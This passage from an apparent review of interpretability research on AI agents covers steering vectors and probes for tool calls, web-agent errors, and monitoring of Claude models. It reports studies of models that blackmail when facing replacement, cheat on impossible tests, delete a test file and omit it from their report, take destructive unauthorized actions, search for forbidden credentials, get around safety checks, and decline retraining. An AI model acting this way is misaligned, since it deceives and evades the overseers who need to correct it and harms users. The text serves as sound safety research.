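The computation around the vector is less compact than the vector itself. Gong and colleagues fully restored the score on analysis prompts by copying in the outputs of 18 components from the execution run, but random sets of 18 components restored 98% of it. When they ranked individual connections between components instead, they needed a circuit of 100,000 connections to recover 81% of the effect. A circuit of 2,000 connections included all 18 components but recovered none of the effect. The study therefore gives strong causal evidence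 for the vector and a good outline of how it forms, but it doesn't identify a small circuit of the kind found in GPT-2 small. It also doesn't explain how the model detects that a request doesn't fit the tool.

### From coding prompts to customer service

To test whether a vector derived from one-word changes in coding prompts works on other kinds of prompts, Gong and colleagues first tried it on requests for web searches, database queries and emails. These prompts used the same scaffold with new tools and verbs. They kept the vector's direction and adjusted its length for each domain using separate examples. The vector flipped every decision in both directions.

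They also wrote requests without an explicit command, such as questions that begin "Is it true that". Subtracting the original vector stopped 93.1% of the calls Qwen3-8B would have made. At 1.5 times the strength, it stopped all of them, while a random vector stopped 16.2%.

The hardest test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers over many turns. Gong and colleagues took Qwen3-8B's conversations about telecom problems, which were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long, included earlier tool calls and offered 16 to 43 tools. They applied the vector, without rescaling it, when the model next had to choose between calling a tool and writing text. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it induced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text, whereas it had flipped every decision on the original prompts. A random vector suppressed 1.5%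 of calls and induced none.

These results show that the direction still affects the decision in a long conversation but no longer determines it. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the vector has become weaker. Subtracting it lowered the call marker's logit by 5.55 on average, about three quarters of its effect on the coding prompts. The model still made most of the calls, so the marker probably had a larger lead over other tokens than in the coding prompts. Adding the vector raised the logit by 19.42, more than twice as much as on the coding prompts, but still failed to produce a call on 30% of turns. Either the model favoured text very strongly on those turns, or the vector also raised the logits of competing tokens. Gong and colleagues report only the marker's logit for these conversations, so either explanation is possible. A larger intervention might also change more decisions, but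 they don't report one for this test.

The same procedure produced a vector in each of the other six models, but results in conversations were mixed. The last column divides the total contribution of features more active on analysis prompts by the total for features more active on execution prompts, so a value above 1 supports the suppression account.

| Model | Calls restored by patching | Calls suppressed in conversations | Calls induced in conversations | Ratio of contributions |
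|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 61.3% | 83.0% | 3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36.7% | 70.0% | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 2.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99% | 88.4% | 7.5% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 91.3% | 69.0% | 1.30 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 100% | 75.0% | 92.0% | 1.61 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 93.5% | 95.5% | 45.0% | 2.11 |

Qwen3-8B, the model studied most closely, has the lowest suppression rate of the seven, so its 36.7% is not typical. The weakest result for inducing calls was 7.5%, in Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers had built this model's vector from telecom conversations rather than coding tasks, so the move from code to customer service can't be the only reason for the drop. Earlier tool calls in the conversation, the larger choice of tools and the length of the text could all contribute, but the test changed all of them at once. Shortening the same conversation step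 by step, or removing its earlier calls, would help separate their effects.

Gong and colleagues used the short paired prompts to analyze how the vector forms. They acknowledge that explicit and implicit requests may reach the same state in different ways, and the same could be true of long conversations. They also examined only the first token, so they don't know whether an induced call chose a sensible tool or helped the customer. By step 120, the bug-fixing agent's text is more than ten times as long as their longest conversation. An agent that reasons before each action also decides whether to call a tool after generating hundreds of tokens, rather than at the first token.

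### Needing a tool and calling one

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found a similar direction without changing any verbs. They ranked thousands of questions by the probability that the model would start a tool call, then subtracted the average activation for the lowest-ranked questions from the average for the highest-ranked. This might not have worked, because a model learns about its tools from the prompt, not from training. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) gives this as the reason its own tool-use vectors had an irregular geometry.

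In Qwen3-4B, adding Chen and colleagues' vector raised the share of questions with a tool call from 7% to 82%, and the model still mostly chose a suitable tool. When the model could run real web searches, its accuracy on questions about obscure subjects rose from 29% to 56%. Adding more of the vector produced malformed calls. Setting every question to the same position along the direction, instead of adding a fixed amount, raised the call rate to only 16%. Chen and colleagues think this removes question-specific information that the decision also depends on. But the positions they tried may also have produced a smaller change than adding the vector did. In a Gemma 4 model, the same method raised the rate to 100%.

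Whether a model calls a tool is a separate question from whether it needs one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes on activations from before the model had generated anything to predict whether it needed a tool. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models, even where a model didn't act on the information. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained separate probes to predict whether the model needed a tool and whether it would call one. The call was also easy to predict, especially from late layers and the last tokens of the prompt.

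*Beyond the Black Box* tests such probes on multi-step agent runs, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Before each action, the researchers averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens, converted them into SAE features and trained two probes on the features. The first predicts whether the step needs a tool, and it was right in 75.3% of held-out steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate, at 81.8% and 81.0%, but the features are something a person can inspect.

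The second probe predicts whether the next tool action carries low, medium or high risk, from looking something up to deleting an account. Its accuracy was 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, only slightly better than the 88.8% and 86.7% it would have scored by always answering "low", because most actions in the data are low-risk. It correctly labelled 71% of high-risk actions for GPT-OSS and 69% for Gemma, which is a better measure of how well it would work as an alarm. Risk labels transferred poorly to another benchmark. In one trading example, the probe rated all five steps as high-risk, although two of them only looked up information.

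The tool-need probe could help catch missed tool calls. In replayed runs, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. It detects about the same share of all steps that need a tool, so it seems to track the task's need for a tool, regardless of whether the model is about to call one. However, it also wrongly flags 23% of the steps that need no tool.

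To test which features matter, the researchers set the most important ones to zero and reran the tool-need probe on ten steps per model. Removing ten features changed 4 of 10 predictions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed only 1 of 10 for Gemma. Because this experiment changes the probe's input but not the model's own activations, it shows what the probe relies on, not what causes the model to call a tool, as the paper points out. Several of the top features have labels such as "numerical values, sequences" and "legal and formal language", so the probe may partly be recognising subjects that often require a tool.

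### Which tool, with what arguments

Whether a model calls a tool depends on one token, the marker that starts the call. The tool's name usually takes several tokens, the arguments may take dozens, and no single token contains the purpose of the call. The bug-fixing agent's output starts with the same marker whether it edits the test or repairs the invoice code. It probably names the same tool too, so only the file path and the new text would differ. Even a perfect tool-call vector could prevent the test edit only by preventing any tool call at that step.

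Control weakens at each of these stages. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations on two or three example requests for each tool, then used the difference between two tools' averages as a steering vector. With 15 invented tools, adding this vector once at the last layer switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78% of cases, depending on the model.

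An edit at the last layer affects only the first token of the tool's name, and the model then continues from the unchanged prompt. The edit could therefore never switch a weather request from "get_weather" to "get_news", because both names start with "get". On a list of real tools, steering often led the model to a tool in the right subject area, such as finance, but to the exact tool in only about a third of cases. Wu and colleagues also tried to change an argument from Tokyo to Paris and failed in all 30 trials. They intervened only at the end of the prompt, so a change at the argument's position might still work.

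They didn't test steering inside a running agent. In a related experiment on 20 airline tasks, they replaced the model's choice of tool with the one that best matched its activations. Across five models, this changed the share of completed tasks by between −30 and +5 percentage points. With so few tasks, none of the changes was statistically significant, but the results provide no evidence that better control of single choices leads to more completed tasks.

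Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *RealControlBench*. In the single-turn part, the model must call a tool, ask for a missing argument, or explain that no suitable tool is available. When something is missing, the user then supplies it, and the model must also make the right call in its next reply. The multi-turn part uses 600 conversations in which tools really run and later steps depend on earlier results. The table compares the unsteered model, a plain instruction in the prompt, and, for each column, the best of five or six steering methods.

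| Model | Method | Right first decision | Right decision and next call | Whole conversation right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 32.0% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| | Instruction | 40.5% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| | Best steering | 42.0% | 18.3% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 25.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| | Instruction | 41.0% | 20.8% | 4.7% |
| | Best steering | 29.2% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 38.7% | 20.5% | 0.5% |
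| | Instruction | 65.7% | 45.3% | 1.0% |
| | Best steering | 46.3% | 26.5% | 1.2% |

On Qwen3-8B, steering slightly beat the instruction on the first decision but did clearly worse when the next call also had to be right. Over whole conversations, the best steering method scored higher on all three models, but only by 6 of 600 conversations for Qwen, 14 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. Picking the best of several methods after seeing the results also favours steering. These models are small and scored low under every method, so stronger ones might respond differently.

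The steering probably failed partly because Cai and colleagues used one fixed vector throughout each conversation, while the right decision changes from turn to turn. In one of their examples, a user wants to copy a file but doesn't say which of two files. A vector that makes the model ask questions helps at this turn, but it is still active at the next one, when the user has named the file and the model should copy it.

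## Why web agents choose page elements that do not exist

For each action, a web agent has to name a button, link or text field on the current page, and agents sometimes name one that isn't there. Aghzal and colleagues studied this error on live websites using most of the standard interpretability tools.

One of their tasks was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, tried to type "Tesla Model 3" into a search box with the placeholder text "Search make, model, or keyword", but the page had no such box. Clicking the "Shop" link in the header would have been a valid action.

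At every step, the model's prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page and a list of available actions, with an instruction in capital letters to use only those. From the second step on, it also contained up to three previous steps. The model then wrote one sentence of reasoning and an action, which consisted mainly of a type (such as "click") and a selector, the piece of code that identifies the element. Aghzal and colleagues counted an action as an error if it wasn't on the list. Their 300 episodes, each at most ten steps long, contained 2,071 actions, of which about 675 (32.6%) were errors.

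The invented elements usually suit the task, and most have names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find". Aghzal and colleagues studied how the model produces them using the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into next-token predictions. When the model was about to write the element's name, the prediction at layer 24 was often the Chinese word for "search", which changed to the English word in later layers. The model therefore seems to represent the general idea of searching first and then put it into words, instead of copying an element from the page.

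### No small set of components

Earlier work had traced some other hallucinations to MLPs whose output outweighs what the attention heads copy from the prompt. To test this for web agents, Aghzal and colleagues took cases where the agent chose a valid action and multiplied each layer's MLP output by ten, one layer at a time. Separately, they added random noise to each attention head. Changing most components made little difference. When a change did cause an error, the agent often produced gibberish such as "VAR-1000000000", unlike the plausible names in natural errors.

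This is fairly weak evidence that no single component matters. Multiplying an output by ten pushes the activations far outside their normal range, so scaling even a component that causes the natural error might produce nonsense. Replacing the output with its average, as in the study of GPT-2 small, would disturb the activations less.

They also changed several components at once, in more than 40 combinations. The best combination tripled the output of all heads in layer 22 and halved the MLP outputs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of errors and broke 2.4% of valid actions. Valid actions are twice as common as errors, so at these rates the change would fix about 60 errors in the whole dataset and break about 33 valid actions.

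Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components. Timing could be another reason for the low fix rate, because they made these changes just before the model wrote the element's name. In the CarMax example, the model had already written that it would type into an input field with a certain placeholder text. If no listed action begins that way, nothing the model writes next can make the action valid, whichever components the researchers change.

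The case study may also have missed a promising group of attention heads. To choose a valid action, the model has to copy a selector from the list. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies heads that copy information from a long input, and links their activity to whether a model stays faithful to that input. According to *DySCO* (2026), these heads make up less than 5% of all heads. The case study didn't test them as a group.

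### The list, the history and the missing twin

Aghzal and colleagues patched activations in cases where the model had written "Search". They had no matching prompts, so they added noise to one part of the prompt and restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time. Judging from their figures, "Search" had a probability of about 0.68 without noise. Adding noise to the task description barely changed this (0.67), but adding it to the action list lowered it to 0.33, so the list influences the choice even though it doesn't include the search box.

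The experiments did not identify which property of the list matters. It might be the number of entries, another text field or the wording of a link. The list is also probably much longer than the task description, so adding noise to it corrupts more of the prompt. Restoring activations didn't narrow this down. The largest recovery, 0.36, came from the residual stream in the last of the 28 layers, where restoring the original state brings back the original prediction almost by definition. Restoring the output of attention or of an MLP recovered less than 0.08.

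The important part of the prompt also varies from step to step. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could copy it from its history. Noise in the list changed the model's decision only when the list was its sole source. An average over all valid steps would therefore mix two routes to the same action and make the list look less important than it is when the model has no other source. (The backup heads in GPT-2 small cause a similar problem, except that here the backup is in the text.)

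Aghzal and colleagues also tried to build matched pairs of runs by removing the action the agent had chosen at the first step and running the model again. This produced an error in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the two runs chose the same element in 28% of pairs, and the pages they reached shared only about half of their words. The researchers conclude that activations can't meaningfully be swapped between the two runs.

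That is a good argument against patching at later steps, but pairs from the first step are still usable because the two prompts differ in only one entry and neither contains any history. In their study of tool calls, Gong and colleagues kept only the pairs in which their change flipped the decision. A researcher could do the same with the 38%, replacing the missing entry with another of equal length so that the positions match. The results would cover only errors triggered by a missing entry, but they could begin to show what in the list the model's choice depends on.

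### Predicting and correcting the error

The probes worked better. Aghzal and colleagues trained them at each layer and at three positions. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.80 on actions from episodes held out from training. Given one random error and one random valid action, this probe would score the error higher about 80% of the time.

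Aghzal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has committed to the error before it starts to write. But the probe may only have learned to recognize difficult situations, such as a page with few links or a run whose previous action failed. A classifier trained only on such visible facts would show how much the activations add, but the paper doesn't include one.

Steering gives stronger evidence. The researchers turned the probe's weights $w$ into a vector of length one that points towards valid actions,

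$$\hat{v} = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each entry of the activations. They added this vector at different positions, layers and strengths. The table gives the best result for each position.

| Position and layer | Errors fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt, layer 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the selector, layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
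| Start of the element's name, layer 18 | 46.3% | 10.1% |

The first row suggests that the direction affects the decision before the model writes anything. If the rates in the second row held for the whole dataset, the share of errors would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%. At twice that strength, the same vector fixed no errors and broke 97% of valid actions.

The 85.4% is uncertain because it is the best of 30 combinations, and the published percentages are consistent with a test on only 41 errors, of which steering fixed 35. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 93%. Steering still did far better than changing components, even when the researchers applied it at the same position, the start of the element's name.

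An error counts as "fixed" if the new action is on the list, even if the agent clicks an irrelevant link instead of "Shop". Aghzal and colleagues don't report whether steered agents completed more tasks or how the results compare with those from a random vector.

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, also found errors that were easy to predict but hard to trace to particular neurons. They predicted unnecessary and missing tool calls in six models from the activity of MLP neurons. When they used about 3% of all neurons, a random set predicted the errors almost as well as a selected one. Changing the neurons that their probe relied on had no more effect than changing others. Steering whole layers worked, and they limited its side effects by steering only when the probe predicted an error. Unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, while correct calls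 on tasks that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Steering only when an error is predicted might also preserve some of the 7% of valid web actions that steering now breaks.

### A small change of format

Aghzal and colleagues then presented the actions as a numbered list instead of JSON and asked the model to reply in the same format. The tasks and selectors stayed the same. The probes became much less accurate, and the best steering vector fixed 58.1% of errors, down from 85.4%, while still breaking 7.0% of valid actions.

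The researchers conclude that the direction is entangled with the prompt format. But it can't depend on the format alone, because it still fixed more than half of the errors. The new figure is consistent with 18 of 31 cases, so the true loss could be from about 7 to 48 percentage points. Training one probe on both formats would show whether the two formats share a more general direction.

Fixes for other tool errors are fragile in a similar way. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested five published methods on single requests. One was the steering method by Wu and colleagues, which reduced wrong tool choices in Llama 3.1 8B from 22.8% to 16.8%. When an equivalent tool with a different name replaced the right one, the error rate was 50.4% without steering and 54.2% with it.

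The last method in the case study was a pretrained sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,072 features. Aghzal and colleagues looked at the ten features that differed most between errors and valid actions, and most of them promoted unrelated tokens. They suggest that SAEs trained on ordinary text lack the concepts an agent needs, but their test is too narrow to establish this. They used the last layer because patching had its largest effect there, but that effect is weak evidence of where the decision forms, and the best probes and steering vectors came from layers 17 and 18. They also judged features by the tokens they promote, and a feature for "none of these options fits" might not promote any revealing token.

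### A habit of searching

Qi and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such errors. They asked six models to call a tool without showing them the list of tools. Across repeated attempts at the same request, the models named the same tool 61 to 78% of the time on average. The researchers then supplied lists in which an equivalent tool had a different name. The more strongly a model preferred its usual tool, the more often it chose wrongly. When a probe detected a conflict between the model's usual tool and the list, the researchers increased the model's attention to the listed names and descriptions. This reduced Llama's error rate with renamed tools from 50.4% to 8.6%.

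A web agent may have a similar habit of starting with a search box. To test this, a researcher could withhold the action list, count how often the model tries to search, and check whether its errors are concentrated on pages without a search box. Such a habit would explain why the agent invents search boxes in particular, but the test would not identify which components produce the habit or should override it.

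### One step or a whole trajectory?

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that current tools can predict the error and steer the agent away from it, but can't explain how the model makes the decision. This is a fair summary of their results, but their broader claim that agents need new methods has less support, because existing tools could still improve several of the tests. In an earlier version of the paper, they acknowledge studying one model on one kind of task with only some of the available methods. They expect other agents to present the same difficulties.

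The probe result will probably carry over to larger models. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to detect incorrect tool calls in 18 models. The average AUC was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with around 8 billion. It is unknown whether the components would be easier to find in a larger model.

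The earlier version also uses the error to illustrate trajectory-level failure, because the action is well formed but follows a plan that doesn't suit the website. Yet a short program could catch this error by comparing the action with the list, as it could many surface-level failures. A different interface can also prevent most such errors. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 nano produced invalid actions 34% of the time when it had to write out the element, but only 2% when it picked a numbered action from a list. When unsure, it tended to pick arbitrarily from the list, so the interface made the bad plan harder to detect without improving it.

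The agent therefore makes a surface-level error, naming an element that isn't there, and a deeper one, planning to search a page that has no search box. Even the plan may go wrong in a single step. Removing one entry from the list could cause the error at the first step, before the agent had any history. Later prompts contained only the last three steps, and no run went beyond ten steps. Aghzal and colleagues don't report whether errors became more common later in a run, which would be some evidence that they build up over the trajectory. By contrast, the bug-fixing agent's decision to edit the test comes at step 120, may depend on any of the steps before it, and can't be checked against a list of valid actions.

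## Internal states of frontier models during agent work

The web-agent study used a small open model and runs of at most ten steps. Companies that build the largest models can apply similar tools to much longer runs, because they have the models' activations and transcripts from training and everyday use. Anthropic has published several such studies of its Claude models. Outsiders can't repeat these studies because the models' parameters are private.

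A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) still listed attribution graphs among the tools used to investigate the model's behaviour. Later investigations rely mainly on simpler tools: features, probes, steering and a method that turns activations into sentences.

### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion. With 12 stories on each of 100 topics, this gave 1,200 stories per emotion. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the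 emotion should be apparent. With $\bar{h}_e$ for the average over all stories about emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}.$$

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. Unrelated properties of a text still affected some readings, so the researchers also removed the directions that account for half of the variance in emotionally neutral text. (Persona vectors come from a similar contrast between average activations.)

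A vector built this way might respond only to emotional words. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues used prompts that differ in a single number, such as the dose of a painkiller that a user reports taking. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

They also tested whether the vectors affect simple choices between two activities. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's preference score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, used in chess ratings, a 212-point increase turns an even choice into a 77% preference. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points.

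The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words, whoever it belongs to, rather than a lasting mood. A high "desperate" reading in an agent's run may therefore only mean that the agent is reading a desperate person's email. In prompts where the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, readings at the token just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better (a correlation of 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message (0.59). Later attention heads can still use an emotion represented at an earlier position.

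### Blackmail and impossible tests

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The "desperate" vector first became active as the model read the executive's pleading emails. It became active again when the model reasoned about its own situation and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

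An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs, though the released version rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the rates as 72% when steering towards desperation and away from calm, and 0% when steering in the opposite direction. Other emotions had less simple effects. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

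A second experiment is closer to the bug-fixing agent's situation. Anthropic gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test inputs shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. Adding this vector increased cheating across similar tasks, while adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

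The model's written reasoning didn't always reveal the steering. When Anthropic subtracted the "calm" vector, the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Steering imposes the vector from outside, so these results don't show how often the model leaves such a state unmentioned when it arises by itself.

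Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the patterns don't imply that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think even this term is too strong. In humans, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions until the threat has passed, but in the model they see only a learned concept that shifts its output. They also argue that human emotions lack a consistent neural signature, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like the meaning of a word than like an emotion.

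Their point about meaning is reasonable, because the same vectors respond to characters in stories. But their claim that the model's attention doesn't narrow needs a measurement to support it. Attention weights depend on the residual stream, so adding a vector could change which positions the heads read. The steering result holds under either description, and it matters more than the name for predicting what an agent will do.

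### Searching training transcripts

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. The tools in the model's *System Card* (2026) include emotion vectors and a tool that searches transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt.

Anthropic first trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. An automated system then used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. For each feature $f$ and transcript $T$, the pipeline takes the highest activation at any token,

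$$s_f(T) = \max_{t \in T} z_{f,t},$$

and flags the transcript if this score falls in the top 1% relative to a reference set of transcripts.

The maximum doesn't dilute brief events the way an average does. But a transcript longer than the reference transcripts has more chances to reach a high score by accident.

The threshold alone would produce many false alarms. Each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, so 50 unrelated features would together flag about 40% of them. A Claude-based program groups the flagged transcripts and removes groups where the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. It then filters the rest for notable behaviour, and people review the most worrying groups.

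In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files describing how its work would be scored. It eventually found them. In another episode, the task required deleting some files, but a bug in the training setup had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this workaround. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral.

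These examples show that the pipeline can find problems worth fixing, but measuring what share of the problems it finds would require a set of transcripts that people had checked without it. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems but never used the feature activations as a training signal.

By June, the method covered much more of the training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports running probes on every transcript during most of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some useful alarms were unexpected. For example, a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a coding run in which the model found the reference solution in the project's history, used it, and presented the result without saying so.

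### Destructive actions in coding sessions

The most systematic experiment in the Mythos Preview card concerns destructive actions, meaning hard-to-reverse actions that the user had not authorised or had even forbidden. Examples include deleting files the user wanted to keep, overwriting a colleague's work, and changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. According to Anthropic, the model tends to push through obstacles in these cases when it should stop and consult the user.

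The researchers collected real examples of destructive actions from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code. They resampled each transcript from just before the destructive action. In some continuations, the model wrote a block of reasoning before acting, which generally made a destructive action less likely. They then repeated the resampling while steering with a large set of emotion vectors, persona vectors and features. Three groups of these had reliable effects.

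| Vectors added | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions ("peaceful", "relaxed") | Less | More |
| Negative emotions ("frustration", "paranoia") | More | Fewer |
| Rigour ("perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical") | More | Fewer |

Anthropic had not expected the effect of positive emotions. It suggests the effect occurs because positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and reason about the risks.

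In runs without steering, the positive-emotion vectors were more active and the other two groups less active just before a destructive action than in similar transcripts where the model went on to write reasoning. This difference might only reflect whether the model was about to act or to think, rather than whether the action was destructive. A comparison with the moments before harmless tool calls would separate the two explanations.

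The steering result is stronger evidence because it measures destructive actions directly. But Anthropic plots the difference between adding and subtracting each vector, so the plot doesn't show how much adding or subtracting alone changes the rate of these actions from its normal level. Anthropic also describes no random-vector control for this experiment. The results come from an earlier version of the model, in which destructive actions were more common.

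The findings seem to contradict those for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating, but the models and the actions differ. Sonnet 4.5 explicitly weighed its options before the blackmail, whereas many destructive actions came with little visible reflection. Mythos Preview also showed the earlier pattern on failing tests: representations of desperation grew with repeated failure and dropped when the model cheated. A low "desperate" reading is therefore not a general sign of safety. After many failures, the bug-fixing agent might edit the test because of something like desperation, but it might also delete the invoice files while its activations suggest a relaxed state.

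The effect on reasoning also bears on Goldenberg and Gross's objection. They want evidence that emotion-like representations change how a system processes a situation, including how fast it decides. Changing how likely the model is to think before it acts is a step toward that evidence, although it is still a change in the text the model writes.

### When a feature for unsafe code causes refusal

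In one session, the user asked the model to finish a task that needed credentials it didn't have. The model reported this, and the user objected that it had done the task before. The model then searched more and more aggressively for credentials in places it was not supposed to look. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active on and off during the search and peaked near the most intrusive step.

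Anthropic found that moderately strengthening this feature made the search less likely, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also made the search less likely, because the model no longer considered the risky method and worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other cases, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

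Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and its bad connotation, so weak activation brings the action to mind and strong activation triggers refusal. As support, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But even those three have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, or less than 2% shared variance, so the similarity is weaker evidence than the refusals.

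A monitor can therefore use the feature to find risky moments, but a developer can't tell from the feature's activation whether the model will act or refuse. A developer who steers at only one strength could also conclude that the feature prevents the behaviour, when weaker steering would encourage it.

Features for persisting after failure, trying a fallback method and finding something valuable were also active in the session, which may help explain why the model continued. Anthropic speculates that the drive to complete the user's task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. Later behaviour is consistent with this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, always to finish the user's task.

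### Turning activations into sentences

A feature's label is short and fixed, so it may leave out what matters about a particular moment. An activation verbalizer instead generates a new description for each activation. To build one, Anthropic trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to take the activation at one token and summarize its content in ordinary language. The June investigations use a verbalizer that is part of a larger system called a natural language autoencoder.

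In one training episode, Mythos Preview behaved much like the bug-fixing agent when it was asked to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that the five tests passed but didn't mention the deletion. The instructions mentioned a reward, but the model never wrote about grading. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, including "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'" just after the deletion.

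A feature for knowingly breaking rules was also active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects its autoencoder was too small to have learned one, and trusts the verbalizer because the descriptions mentioned grading so often. It did not test whether this awareness influenced the deletion.

A verbalizer can confabulate, adding plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. Because it is a language model, it might describe an activation that represents "deleted a test" and add a worry about grades, since such worries often follow in text. Anthropic treats a concept as well supported when it appears consistently, especially across several tokens. This guards better against random errors than systematic ones, since the verbalizer could make the same mistake at every token.

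Anthropic gives an example of why descriptions of a model's internal states need to be interpreted cautiously. In a simulated conversation about autonomy and retraining, Claude Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent to the retraining and said it would not sabotage anything. The descriptions of its internal states at the same tokens mentioned "weighing sabotage". This could reflect something the model left unsaid, or just the subject of the conversation.

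Descriptions and features can also suggest different interpretations of an action. When a safety check stopped Mythos Preview from including a dangerous setting in a script, the model wrote a version in which the user would add the setting later. Features for evasion and policy violation were active, which suggests deliberate wrongdoing, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong.

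The timing of these signals can be more informative than their labels, because it can distinguish an accident from a later cover-up that a whole-session label would lump together. In another session, the model had instructions not to read records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when the model widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less exact.

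The June card also uses verbalizers to investigate why an agent stopped working. Claude Mythos 5 had instructions to search a collection of papers exhaustively, but it stopped after one tool call. The verbalizers' descriptions of its final message mentioned an exhausted token budget, although 2.43 million tokens remained. If this was the cause, telling the model that it had plenty of tokens left might keep it working, but the card doesn't report testing this.

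### Unspoken awareness of tests

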